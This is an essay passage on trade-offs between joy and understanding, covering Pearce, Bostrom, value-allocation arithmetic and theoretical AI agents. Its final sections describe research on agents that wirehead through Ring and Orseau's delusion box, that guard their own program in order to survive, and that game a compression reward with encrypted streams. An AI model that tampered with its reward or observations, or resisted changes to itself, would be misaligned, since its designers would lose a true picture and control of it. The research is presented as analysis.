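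Wrenn also offers three explanations of why we care about truth for its own sake even if it has no value in itself. Caring about it may be good for us, since basic research often has useful results. We may come to like true beliefs because we associate them with success, much as we come to like a product that advertisers show with pleasant pictures. Or truth may be the built-in aim of believing, as checkmate is the aim of chess. Checkmate has no value in itself, but a player has to treat it as a goal.

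These explanations, like Silverstein's account of why people refuse the experience machine, weaken the evidence that truth is good in itself, but they don't show that we want it only as a means. Wrenn accepts that it may be appropriate to care about truth for its own sake, and that one person might endure three seconds of mild discomfort for a useless truth and another three minutes, without either being wrong. That is enough for a coherent trade, because the second person has an exchange rate between comfort and truth even if nobody is obliged to share it.

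The argument from trivia is also much less damaging to understanding than to accuracy. Wrenn allows that understanding, if it is an intrinsic good, may be worth more than truth. A pluralist could agree with him about the Smiths and the Joneses, and say that accuracy matters only as part of understanding how things are and why. A singer who held this view might not mind thinking her chance of success was 45% when it was 40%. She would mind much more if she consoled herself after a rejection with the false belief that the judges were jealous, because she would then misunderstand why she was rejected.

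### Choosing one's own illusions

The singer cannot work out which bias is best for her and then adopt it. To find that it is 0.1, she has to know how much her optimism will harm her, which depends on how likely she is to get in. But once she knows that her chance is 40%, she no longer believes that it is 50%.

Yudkowsky argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that to choose wisely when to be irrational, you would first need an accurate picture of the consequences. You would then have to forget the picture and forget that you had forgotten it. He doubts that people can do this, since nobody can decide to believe that the sky is green. The alternative is to remain biased without knowing the consequences, which he calls "willful stupidity".

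His example is a driver who overestimates his skill, spends a year happily unconcerned and wears no seat belt, and then crashes. He would have needed to know how well he really drove to decide whether the happy year was worth the risk. The same problem arises in the singer's case if she misjudges the stakes. If bad decisions made her lose 10d² instead of d², a bias of 0.1 would bring 0.02 of joy and a loss of 0.1, so one such occasion would cancel the gains from eight ordinary ones.

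Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the problem because nobody in their model chooses a bias. They see the process as unconscious, and people don't know their beliefs are biased. They suggest we begin with optimistic beliefs and think harder when more is at stake, and they cite experiments in which people judge probabilities more accurately when they have more to lose. That may describe us well, but it doesn't give the singer a way to choose her own illusions.

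A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2006 essay asked about someone who does better at a job interview because he overestimates his chances. Brunnermeier and Parker leave out this benefit, since in their model the changes optimism makes to people's actions only do harm. Another reader replied that the interviewer responds to confident behaviour, not to the belief behind it, so the applicant should look for another way to appear confident. A third pointed out that self-deception might still be the easiest way, and that this particular error might do little harm. He could be right, but the applicant would need an accurate idea of his chances to know whether he could safely cancel his other interviews.

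Yudkowsky's argument is less effective against people who just choose not to find something out. A man who refuses a test for an inherited disease doesn't have to believe anything false or forget anything he knows. He only has to judge that the result wouldn't improve his decisions enough, which he can do without knowing it. A doctor who knows the result could also help him by agreeing to tell him only if a treatment becomes available.

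But he does have to be right about how useful the result would be. If he refuses the test because there is no treatment and then avoids all news about the disease because it upsets him, he won't find out when a treatment appears.

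## Minds that can redesign themselves

The opera singer's mood followed her beliefs, so she could enjoy the wait more by overestimating her chances. If she could raise her mood directly, she could enjoy the wait just as much with an accurate forecast. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposes to make this possible for everyone, first with better drugs and later by rewriting the genes that govern mood. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to enhance people's thinking as well as their feelings. Both are transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. If they are right about what is possible, some trade-offs between joy and understanding may exist only because of how human brains work now.

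### Raising the baseline

Pearce wants to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. He doubts that better circumstances could ever achieve this, because a person's mood drifts back towards a hedonic set point that depends heavily on genes. For example, the elation of winning the lottery or getting married wears off. He would therefore raise the set point, so that mood drifts back to a higher level.

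*The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* distinguishes the treadmill, which is the tendency of good and bad events to lose their effect on mood, from the set point, which is the level to which mood returns. Pearce sometimes writes of dismantling the treadmill, but his proposal works better if he keeps it. If a chemist's delight at each discovery never faded, she would eventually be as happy as her brain allowed, and her next discovery couldn't feel like good news.

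BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, an essay on one of Pearce's websites, opens with an objection along these lines from the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert. He advises anyone offered a permanent happiness pill to run away, because emotion is a compass and a compass stuck on north is worthless. The essay replies that people could always be happy without always being equally happy. David Hume suggested in 1779 that animals might have lived in constant enjoyment and felt less pleasure, instead of pain, when they needed food or rest. On this view, the difference between one feeling and another guides behaviour, wherever both lie on the scale from pain to pleasure.

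Suppose a chemist feels −4 about a failed experiment, 1 about a routine one and 6 about a breakthrough. If we add 50 to each, she feels 46, 51 and 56. An even chance of failure or breakthrough averaged 1 before the change, the same as routine work, and both average 51 after it. If she chooses by average feeling, the change makes her far happier without altering any of her decisions.

But suppose her brain can't register anything above 52. A breakthrough then feels like 52 and the gamble averages 49, so she sticks to routine work at 51. Even without a ceiling, she would stop looking for something better if she looks only when she feels below 5, because after the change she would never feel that low. Pearce answers that raising the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, strengthens motivation and makes more activities rewarding. If so, the descendants he imagines won't settle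 for a failed experiment at 46. But that is a claim about what particular drugs and genes do, and it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

He also makes a bolder suggestion that conflicts with his reply to Gilbert. Déjà vu makes unfamiliar things feel familiar, and he infers that things could likewise feel new when they aren't, so every second of life could be as thrilling as watching the Creation. A chemist who felt this way would be as thrilled by a contaminated sample as by a new element. She would in effect have taken Greg Stock's pill for life, because she could no longer learn anything from the thrill.

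### Does judgement survive?

Pearce's main evidence comes from hyperthymic people, who are unusually cheerful all their lives without being manic. According to BLTC, they still have better and worse days and enjoy some activities more than others, so their feelings continue to guide them around a higher baseline. This supports the claim that a high set point can leave room for differences in feeling.

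The example of hyperthymic people is weaker evidence about judgement. Psychiatrists tend to call very cheerful people manic if their cheerfulness ruins their finances, and hyperthymic if it doesn't, so the hyperthymic group will include people with sound judgement partly because of how psychiatrists sort them. BLTC also concedes that ordinary people think the hyperthymic see the world too favourably, while the hyperthymic think everyone else is too gloomy. We can't settle that by asking either group, but we could have both forecast events over a year and score the forecasts.

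Pearce also cites tuberculosis patients in the 1950s whose doctors gave them iproniazid, the first of a family of antidepressants. After a few weeks many felt exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed, and he reports that the effect, unlike that of most recreational drugs, didn't wear off. This evidence is also about mood, and nobody seems to have checked whether the patients became worse at noticing their own mistakes.

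Mania gives the strongest grounds for worry, and Pearce describes it candidly. People in a euphoric mania may spend recklessly or believe they have a divine mission, and they find it hard to see that anything could be wrong because everything feels right. He expects future people to combine the drive of such states with calm and stability. But losing the sense that something might be wrong matters most here, and he needs to show that a very high mood can exist without that loss.

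Pearce has a better argument about criticism. Scholars often take an objection to their work as an attack on themselves, and he thinks happier ones might welcome it. We can apply this to the man who refused a test for an inherited disease because his contentment would be 10 if he knew he was healthy, 8 if he stayed unsure and 0 if he knew he was ill. If a new drug raised the last figure to 7, the test would leave him at 8.5 on average, and he would take it even if the result were useless. Adding 100 to all three figures wouldn't help, because the test would still lower his contentment by 3 on average. To make him more willing to learn the truth, the drug has to shrink the difference between how good and bad news make him feel, which is the difference that Gilbert wants a compass to show. A moderate reduction may be worthwhile, since a man who feels 7 on learning that he is ill still has a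 reason to look for treatment, though he may not bother if he feels 9.99.

Sound judgement wouldn't guarantee fitting feelings. Pearce imagines that a friend suffers a terrible accident. She remains happy, though less than before, and you remain ecstatic while working harder than any present human could to restore her. Many people will feel that grief is missing here. You could believe truly that the accident was terrible, and act on that belief, while feeling only a little less wonderful, just as a thermometer that reads 30 degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer, and anyone who knows about the error can correct for it. But you would experience her injury as a smaller pleasure, and someone who wants feelings to suit their objects will count that as a loss. Pearce asks why happiness should need justifying any more than an experience of red does. The comparison doesn't quite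 help him, because an experience of red can also fail to fit its object, as when someone sees red while looking at grass.

Pearce also describes a loss that does affect understanding. People with Anton's syndrome are blind and don't know it, and in his account they no longer grasp what sight is. He thinks our joyful descendants might lose their grasp of suffering in a similar way, and that they would be fortunate to lose it. Yet elsewhere he wants them to remember past atrocities, so that nobody repeats them, and perhaps to rescue suffering creatures on other planets. They might know many facts about pain, as a person blind from birth can know a lot about colour, but they would not understand what it was like to live as we do. To understand that, they would need to feel some pain, perhaps only for an afternoon in a life of a thousand years, and it isn't obvious that any redesign of the brain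 could remove that need.

In a later reply to critics, Pearce says he expects engineers to build states that serve the functions of pain without its unpleasantness, as robots can already avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything. But he concedes that some acts of judgement or self-examination might require an unpleasant feeling. If they do, he says, people who value those capacities more than ending suffering may not want what he proposes.

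His reasons for keeping science are mostly practical. People need to look after themselves, and a rescue mission to another planet would take advanced technology and a very long time. He mentions that a utilitarian may not mind whether our descendants become brilliant thinkers or people with electrodes in their pleasure centres. Gradients of bliss may therefore preserve understanding for a pluralist who values it for its own sake, but their inventor could give it up once it was no longer useful.

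### Two capacities to enhance

In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom distinguishes three general capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to remain healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special abilities such as appreciating music or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with appropriate feelings to situations and other people. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of these capacities far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for us to become posthuman.

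A being with either extraordinary joy or a vast intellect can therefore be posthuman, even if it is ordinary in the other respect. But because Bostrom's third capacity includes feeling appropriately, constant bliss would be a poor way to enhance it. Someone who felt ecstatic at a funeral would have more joy than we do but, in that respect, less emotional capacity.

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, published the same year, is written as a letter from the reader's possible future self. The future self urges the reader to bring about three transformations, which would secure life, improve the mind and raise well-being. Success at one of these tasks doesn't ensure success at another.

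If joy and understanding are complementary, as in the product model, a woman with a higher baseline of joy should require more joy in exchange for each unit of understanding she loses. With 5 units of each, she needs 1.25 more units of joy to make up for losing one unit of understanding. With 55 units of joy and 5 of understanding, she needs 13.75 more. On this model, a woman who accepted Pearce's offer would have more reason than before to protect her understanding.

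### Dividing a hundred units

A single genetic change might raise a woman's mood for life without taking anything from her studies. A trade-off returns when she, or a whole civilisation, must decide how to use limited time, energy and matter. She can't spend the same hour studying and relaxing in the bath, and a planet full of laboratories has less room for anything else. Better technology would not remove the limit. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that unless current physics is badly wrong, our decisions can create only a finite amount of value, partly because nothing travels faster than light.

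Suppose a mind has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce one unit of either joy (J) or understanding (U). If it values the result at J + 2U, it should put everything into understanding, because each unit moved there from joy adds 1 to the total value. If it values the result at √J + 2√U, each further unit of either good adds less than the one before, and it should put 20 units into joy and 80 into understanding. At that point one more unit of either would add about 0.112, so moving resources between them gains nothing. If it values the product of joy and understanding, it should divide the resources equally.

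The divisions also change in different ways when joy and understanding take different amounts of resources to produce. Joy may well come to take less than understanding, since an electrode in the rat's brain can produce it without any learning. The last column shows what happens if a unit of resources produces three units of joy but still only one of understanding.

| Value of the result | Resources for joy at equal cost | Resources for joy when joy is three times cheaper |
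|---|---|---|
| J + 2U | 0 | 100 |
| √J + 2√U | 20 | about 43 |
| J × U | 50 | 50 |

The mind with a fixed exchange rate switches from pure understanding to pure joy as soon as a unit of resources produces more than two units of joy, although its values have not changed. Anyone who holds such values should expect to end up with whichever good yields more value per unit of resources at her exchange rate, and advanced technology may greatly reduce the resources needed to produce joy.

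The extreme case is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an online essay, doubts that it would have any value. Its author values other minds in proportion to their likeness to human ones, and a universe filled with whatever bliss takes the fewest resources to produce might share nothing else with us. A reader objects that if humans had no sense of humour and someone invented one, we might dismiss that too. He suggests giving some of the universe to whatever impartial reasoning recommends and some to what people like us enjoy. The root formula leads to a similar compromise within one mind, because the first few units of each good are worth so much.

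Greater wealth can also change the division. Suppose a man values his life at 10√J + U, where J and U are the resources he spends on joy and understanding. With 20 units he should spend them all on joy. With 1,000 he should spend 25 on joy and 975 on understanding, because each unit after the 25th adds more value if spent on understanding. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the same reasoning to consider whether very rich people will eventually spend most of their money on others. It points out that the answer depends on which desires fade most slowly, and that someone may coherently think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000. For such a person, greater wealth would never move resources from joy to anything else.

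### Minds with different rates

If a hedonist and someone who values only understanding each control 50 units of resources, they can spend them separately and produce 50 units of joy and 50 of understanding. Forethought asks whether people with different values could do better than that. Its example is hedonists and admirers of wisdom agreeing to create a shared society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, an outcome it calls a hybrid good. If each unit of resources spent on these beings produced 0.8 units of joy and 0.8 of understanding, pooling all 100 units would give both parties 80. At 0.4 units of each, both would get only 40 and would prefer to spend their resources separately.

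Forethought doubts that large gains of this sort are likely between people who want as much of a good as possible. At present, hedonists and their critics agree on curing diseases and ending poverty. But as technology improves, the most pleasurable life may become an undifferentiated state of bliss, unlike anything the critics want. If the hedonist learns to get 10 units of joy from each unit of resources, he can produce 500 on his own, and he would join the shared society only if it produced more than 5 per unit. Beings who also had to understand quantum mechanics probably couldn't produce that much.

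Compromise is easier if one side wants something limited. Forethought's example is a group with common-sense values that takes the Milky Way and leaves every other galaxy to people who want the greatest total well-being. Someone who only wanted the laws of nature discovered might be as easy to please. A few thousand well-equipped laboratories could be enough for that, and everything else could go to a hedonist. Someone who wanted as many minds as possible to understand those laws would be harder to satisfy.

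### When the discoveries run out

Bastian (2018) complains in *The Other Side of Happiness* that we rarely consider what it would mean to succeed completely in increasing pleasure and reducing pain. Bostrom does so at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world at technological maturity, where machines can do whatever physics allows. People there don't need to work for a living, a condition Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. They also lose most of their reasons for doing other things, since a machine could exercise their muscles for them or put a language straight into their heads. He calls this deep redundancy.

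Research is redundant in the deep sense, because a machine would do it better. We may also run out of things worth finding out. There will always be new facts about the positions of pebbles, but there may be only a few deep laws. Suppose that only 30 units of understanding exist, at one unit of resources each. A mind that values J + 2U would then choose 30 units of understanding and 70 of joy. So would a mind that uses the root formula, which would otherwise choose 80 units of understanding, and a mind that multiplies, which would otherwise choose 50. Someone who gives understanding lexical priority would also take the 30 and spend the rest on joy. Everyone in these examples who values understanding at all would therefore make the same choice, even if they disagreed about exchange rates.

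This holds only for discovery, though, since students could still learn from famous proofs after the last theorem had been proved. Living among known truths would not be wholly strange either, because adults already make smaller discoveries than they did as babies. Working out that a hidden toy still exists, for example, is a more important discovery than most scientists ever make.

Pearce thinks that engineers will make boredom impossible. Bostrom agrees that technology could remove the feeling, but he distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life, which might be a defect even if the person never felt bored. For example, a man who reread one page for ever with fresh delight might still be missing something. Theologians have a related dispute about heaven. *In Defence of Inactivity* rejects the popular view that the blessed must go on developing for ever to escape tedium, and argues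 that a heaven without progress deals with boredom better. This is plausible for understanding, since a mathematician can enjoy a proof she has known for thirty years without waiting for the next one.

Bostrom also lists what would survive deep redundancy, including pleasure, experiences of beauty and truth, activities people do for their own sake, artificial purposes, and ties to other people and traditions that a machine can't replace. The artificial purposes matter most for a frustrated researcher. A mathematician could set out to prove a theorem without asking the machine that already has the proof, much as a golfer refuses to carry the ball to the hole. She would need to care about doing it unaided, and if she couldn't make herself care, she could have the machine edit her brain so that she did.

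### Editing the exchange rate

Such edits could also remove a desire. Pearce expects that once people stop ageing, the planet will have room for few children, and he suggests using biotechnology to curb the desire for them. By the same logic, if discoveries ran out, people could remove their curiosity so that they wouldn't miss making them.

Suppose a mind has 5 units of joy and 5 of understanding, and values each unit of understanding as much as 2 units of joy. By its own standard, its life is worth 15. It can edit itself to place no value on understanding, but it foresees that it would then trade away all its understanding and end up with 12 units of joy. By its present standard that life is worth only 12, so it refuses the edit. If someone made the edit anyway, the mind would count only joy and would approve of the change, because it would have 12 units instead of 5.

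The mind refuses the edit because of what its successor would do at the new rate. If it were certain to stay at (5, 5), it would lose nothing by its present standard, unless it also cared which values it had. It could accept some other edits. An edit that led to (16, 0) would score 16 at the present rate, so a mind that valued understanding for its own sake could agree to stop valuing it.

A mind at (12, 0) with a rate of 0 would likewise refuse an edit that led back to (5, 5), because it would expect to lose 7 units of joy. Each mind prefers its own rate to the other's. This breaks none of the four conditions of coherence, because they concern a mind's preferences at one time.

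Changing rates carelessly can still leave a mind worse off. At a rate of 2, the mind at (5, 5) would give up 3 units of joy for 2 of understanding, which takes it to (2, 7) and a score of 16. If it then changed its rate to 0, it would trade those 2 units of understanding back for 1 unit of joy and end at (3, 5). It would then have less joy than it started with and the same understanding, which is worse at either rate. If it had known the edit was coming, it would not have made the first trade.

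Pearce would rely on the verdict people give after they have been redesigned. He compares us to a five-year-old who knows a few facts about love and sex, and says that anyone who tried the joyful life would choose it and never have second thoughts. He is right that we may not know what we are refusing. But having no second thoughts proves little if the procedure removes the values that would prompt them, as with the drug that made a man love sorting buttons.

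Relying only on the earlier verdict would prevent people from ever outgrowing anything. An eight-year-old girl might refuse to become someone who gives up an afternoon's play to read about the French Revolution, but her older self is glad to have become that person. In her case, at least, the change came from learning what history was like, rather than from someone directly altering how much she valued understanding.

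That suggests asking what the mind would want if it knew more and thought longer. Forethought gives two reasons not to expect much from this. First, people may not care what they would want after more reflection. If you suspected that after countless years of reflection you would spend the money for your partner's birthday present on strangers, you would probably still buy the present. Second, if no moral facts exist apart from what people value, the exchange rate people reach could depend on how they reflect, including how far they let reflection take them from their starting point. Someone who allowed only small departures might go from 2 to 1.8, and someone with no such limit might reach 0.

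Suppose a mind has no exact rate and values a unit of understanding at anything from 1 to 3 units of joy. It can't rank (5, 5), meaning 5 units of joy and 5 of understanding, against (12, 0), because the first scores between 10 and 20 depending on the rate, while the second always scores 12. It could edit its rate to exactly 2 without going against its values, since it would only be settling something they left open. But if it edited its rate to 0, which is outside the range, it would then accept (6, 0) in place of (5, 5), a bad trade at every rate in its original range.

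Some people would say that the edited mind is a different person, so its approval is just someone else's opinion. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* treats identity as a matter of degree and counts large changes to a mind as partial deaths. Pearce answers a similar worry by pointing out that people who buy lottery tickets don't fear that somebody else will enjoy the winnings. But unlike a lottery prize, which mainly changes what a person has, an edit to the exchange rate between joy and understanding changes what they would do with it. A woman who has spent her life on physics may reasonably feel that her successor is throwing her work away.

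The most useful evidence would come from a month's trial, like the one for Stock's pill. The mind could set its rate to 0, live at (12, 0), and then have its old rate and understanding restored. It would have to set a timer for the return, because during the trial it would refuse to come back. If it learned nothing important, it would still value understanding at 2. If it found that great joy was better than it had imagined, it might lower the rate. At any rate below 1.4, (12, 0) would be the better life by the mind's own standard, and it could accept the edit.

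Memory could spoil the trial, because people recall a mood poorly when they are no longer in it. The mind could keep a diary during the month, but it would no longer care about accuracy for its own sake, and it would have a motive to exaggerate if it expected to go on wanting bliss. For these reasons, an outside observer should keep the record.

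## Artificial agents that seek reward or seek knowledge

A mind that can edit its own values could instead keep them and edit what it sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Ring and Orseau asked which artificial agents would do this. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its world that can replace anything the agent observes, much as Nozick's machine does. They argued that agents designed to collect reward, reach goals or make correct predictions would all come to rely on the box, while an agent designed to gain knowledge would not.

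### Four agents and a box

The agents are mathematical ideals with unlimited computing power, modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. An agent starts with a probability for every world that a computer program could produce. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected utility, receives an observation, and rules out the worlds that don't fit it.

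Each action has two parts. One affects the world, as a robot's movements would, and the other is a program that determines how the box changes the next observation. At first the box changes nothing, and the agent has to explore to discover that the box exists. All four agents reason the same way but have different utilities and weigh the future differently.

| Agent | Utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
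| Reward-seeking | The reward, a number from 0 to 1 in its latest observation | Sets the number to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Shows itself observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction of its next observation, otherwise 0 | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability it had assigned to everything it has observed | Does not use it consistently |

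Suppose the reward-seeker thinks the box exists with probability p, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but goes unused. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step, since the box would supply a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would always get the full reward in a world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and if r is 0.9, once it is about 91% sure. Higher rewards without the box only delay its use, because enough exploration can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

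The goal-seeker halves the value of its goal for each step of delay. Suppose its goal is to see a finished bridge. Building one takes 10 steps, but the box could produce the right observations in 3, with probability p. The real bridge is worth at most 1/1,024 and the box at least p/8, so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/128. The box is enough because the agent's designers defined the goal by what it observes, and a convincing picture of a bridge meets that definition.

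The prediction-seeker's utility penalises errors without rewarding knowledge, so it can get a perfect score with almost no understanding. This is true even though it seems closer to someone who wants accurate beliefs. In a complicated world it will keep making mistakes while it learns, but it can avoid them by programming the box to show a blank screen for ever. Its predictions will then all be correct, though it will have stopped learning about anything else.

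The knowledge-seeker does best when it sees things it thought unlikely, because such observations rule out many possible worlds. Suppose an agent looks at three lights, each on or off, and considers all eight patterns equally likely. Whichever pattern it sees had a probability of 1/8, which gives a utility of −0.125. If the agent instead orders the box to show three lights on, it already knows what it will see. That observation has a probability of 1 and a utility of −1, so the agent prefers to look at the real lights.

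In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent can easily give itself a reward it hasn't earned, but it can't put new knowledge into its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He suspects that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial aim that an agent can't fake in this way.

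The argument about the knowledge-seeker is weaker than the other three. Ring and Orseau make it for an ideal version that plans with full knowledge of the true world but scores its observations by what it would have expected beforehand. They expect an agent that has to learn about the world to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They also claim only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box consistently, so it may still try the box to see how it works.

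### A reward is only a number

A reward signal is not evidence of felt joy. The reward in Ring and Orseau's model is a number in the agent's observation, and nothing in the model implies that anyone enjoys receiving it. The difference between the knowledge-seeker and the other agents therefore doesn't show that only the knowledge-seeker prefers truth to joy.

Subtracting 5 from every reward, like adding 50 to all of the chemist's feelings, would change no choices, provided that the agent can't affect how many rewards it gets. So we can't tell from the numbers whether it feels pleasure or misery. The term "wireheading", for an agent's tampering with its own reward, comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current to the reward centres of their brains. We have other grounds for suspecting that rats feel something, such as how closely their brains resemble ours, but a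 number between 0 and 1 is no reason to suspect that an artificial agent does.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the "inner" reward it would have observed without tampering, and both from the true utility of the state of the world. These three quantities, none of which is a feeling, can differ. For example, an agent that makes its sensor always report 1 will observe a reward of 1 even if the inner reward is 0.

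Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's use of the box with human drug use, but they add that the agent can still reason and receive information. It needs to change only one number in each observation, so it can leave the rest unchanged. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations of the world, so they stop receiving information about it. The reward-seeker can therefore get its reward without giving up any accuracy, although it no longer needs accuracy to get that reward.

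That changes in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, where the world can damage the agent by reading and rewriting its program. The box already gives the reward-seeker the maximum reward, so it only has to prevent changes to the program that keeps the box running. It then acts like an agent whose sole aim is to survive, and learns about the world to avoid danger. The prediction-seeker faces a harder choice, because looking out for danger exposes it to observations it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, but survival alone is not enough, because it still has to find things out.

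### The lure of static

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent might watch television static forever. Twenty random black or white dots form one of 1,048,576 equally likely patterns, so watching them has a utility of about −0.000001, much higher than the −0.125 the agent got from the three lights. The agent works properly only in worlds without chance, so it treats each dot as part of a fixed pattern that it hasn't learned yet.

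The same weakness could lead the agent back to the box if the box could generate random observations. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the argument that the agent will prefer the real world assumes that the box can't.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, dealt with this by designing an agent that allows for chance and seeks only information about which world it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the older kind of agent entropy-seeking and the newer kind information-seeking.

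An entropy-seeker and an information-seeker would choose differently between a coin known to be fair and a coin that is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. The entropy-seeker prefers to toss the fair coin because the result is harder to predict. Its toss has 1 bit of entropy, compared with about 0.81 bits for the doubtful coin, which has a 75% chance of landing heads. The information-seeker prefers the doubtful coin. It would gain nothing from the fair coin, since neither result would change its beliefs about the world. It expects to gain about 0.31 bits from the doubtful coin, because tails would prove that the coin is fair and heads would make it more likely to be double-headed.

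The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid with a source of random noise beside the agent's starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while an information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the grid normally. The grid was designed to trap the entropy-seeking agents, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it would arise.

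Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Understanding includes knowing what would happen if you acted differently, so this agent comes closer to it than the prediction-seeker, which only has to be right about what it actually sees.

Even the improved agent values only what it can still learn. If it knew everything about its world, no future would offer it more information, so it would have no reason to prefer the real world to the box. A person who values understanding for its own sake may still want to live among things she already understands.

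### Caring about the world through a model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raises a different objection to knowledge-seekers in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He points out that their utility is very specialised, whereas people will want to build agents for many other purposes. He also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

In his alternative, the agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from that model. He gives his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he thinks they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would mislead him about how they are. He can still watch a film, because he knows it depicts a make-believe world.

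Hibbard illustrates the idea with a world of three true-or-false variables. They follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can observe two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace its observations with anything it chooses.

If the agent watches the real variables, it can work out the hidden one. If it starts to fake its observations, its guesses will soon be right only 99% of the time, and as random changes accumulate, they will end up little better than a coin toss. The agent can predict this from its model, so it leaves its observations alone. Faking them can't raise its score, because the score depends on the hidden variable itself.

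This agent values accuracy only as a means to an end. Hibbard acknowledges that in a world without chance, an agent that had learned a correct model would no longer need to observe anything. He gives two examples rather than a proof that such agents never deceive themselves. His method also requires designers to know enough about the world to describe what the agent should care about, and it may fail if nothing in the agent's model fits that description.

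In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) applies the idea to himself. He avoids methamphetamine because he predicts, using his model of the world, that it would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. The mind that refused to edit its exchange rate reasoned the same way.

An agent with an accurate model may still care about the wrong things. In a talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxies with tiny molecular smiley faces. The faces are real and the AI makes no mistake about them, but its programmers wanted joy and specified something that usually goes with it. Hibbard's method would let designers include both joy and understanding in an agent's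 utility, but they would still have to describe each correctly and choose a rate of exchange.

### Fun as compression

That rate might be unnecessary under a theory by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one kind of joy would be the experience of coming to understand. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) starts from the fact that anyone who finds a regularity in data can describe the data more briefly. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write, yet it shortens the description of every falling apple. Schmidhuber proposes that curious minds get an internal reward in proportion to the number of bits they save.

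The theory distinguishes beauty from interest. Among comparable things, an observer finds the one with the shortest description most beautiful, but it stays interesting only while its description is getting shorter. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress, and so is a song we have just heard ten times. White noise is boring because nobody can compress it, and a song in a wholly unfamiliar style may be boring for a similar reason. We enjoy things in between, whose patterns we can still learn.

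Schmidhuber taught himself to juggle three balls after he turned 25, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned idiotically whenever he improved. His small daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up. He thinks jokes make us smile for a similar reason, because they reveal an unexpected connection that lets us describe familiar things more briefly.

He doesn't claim that all pleasure comes from compression, and he excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. His theory therefore merges understanding with, at most, the fun of learning, and still leaves a person to trade understanding against pleasures like these.

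Even the fun of learning may be separable from learning, since Greg Stock's pill would supply the fun alone. Schmidhuber could reply that the pill makes the internal reward misfire, but then the reward and the learning progress would be two different things. He suggested testing his theory by asking people to rate their enjoyment as they learned to predict a sequence, to see whether it peaked when they were improving fastest. Such a peak would show that enjoyment and progress usually go together, but not that they are the same.

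Schmidhuber's recent work is more about choosing what to learn than about feelings. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) treat interest as a way of guessing which tasks or data will allow further progress. They think self-improving AI systems will need to make such guesses.

### The encrypted stream

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (The New Atlantis, 2009). In a talk that MIRI published, Yudkowsky said that Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the one goal an AI would need, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could satisfy this goal far better by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key.

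Suppose the device encrypts a million ones. Without the key, the result looks random, and the AI needs about a million bits to record it. Once it has the key, it can replace that record with a program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, that repeats the encryption. This shortens the record by more than 99%, and the AI can start again with a new key. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes this as an option that scores much higher than art and science on Schmidhuber's measure, but much lower on what he actually valued.

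The trick works because the AI can choose its own data. If a set of observations takes 1,000 bits to describe at first, then 700 and finally 400, the total reward is 600, the difference between the first description and the last. With a fixed set of data, the AI therefore gets the most reward by finding the shortest final description, which is also the best understanding of the data. But an AI that can add to its data can also get reward by making the first description needlessly long.

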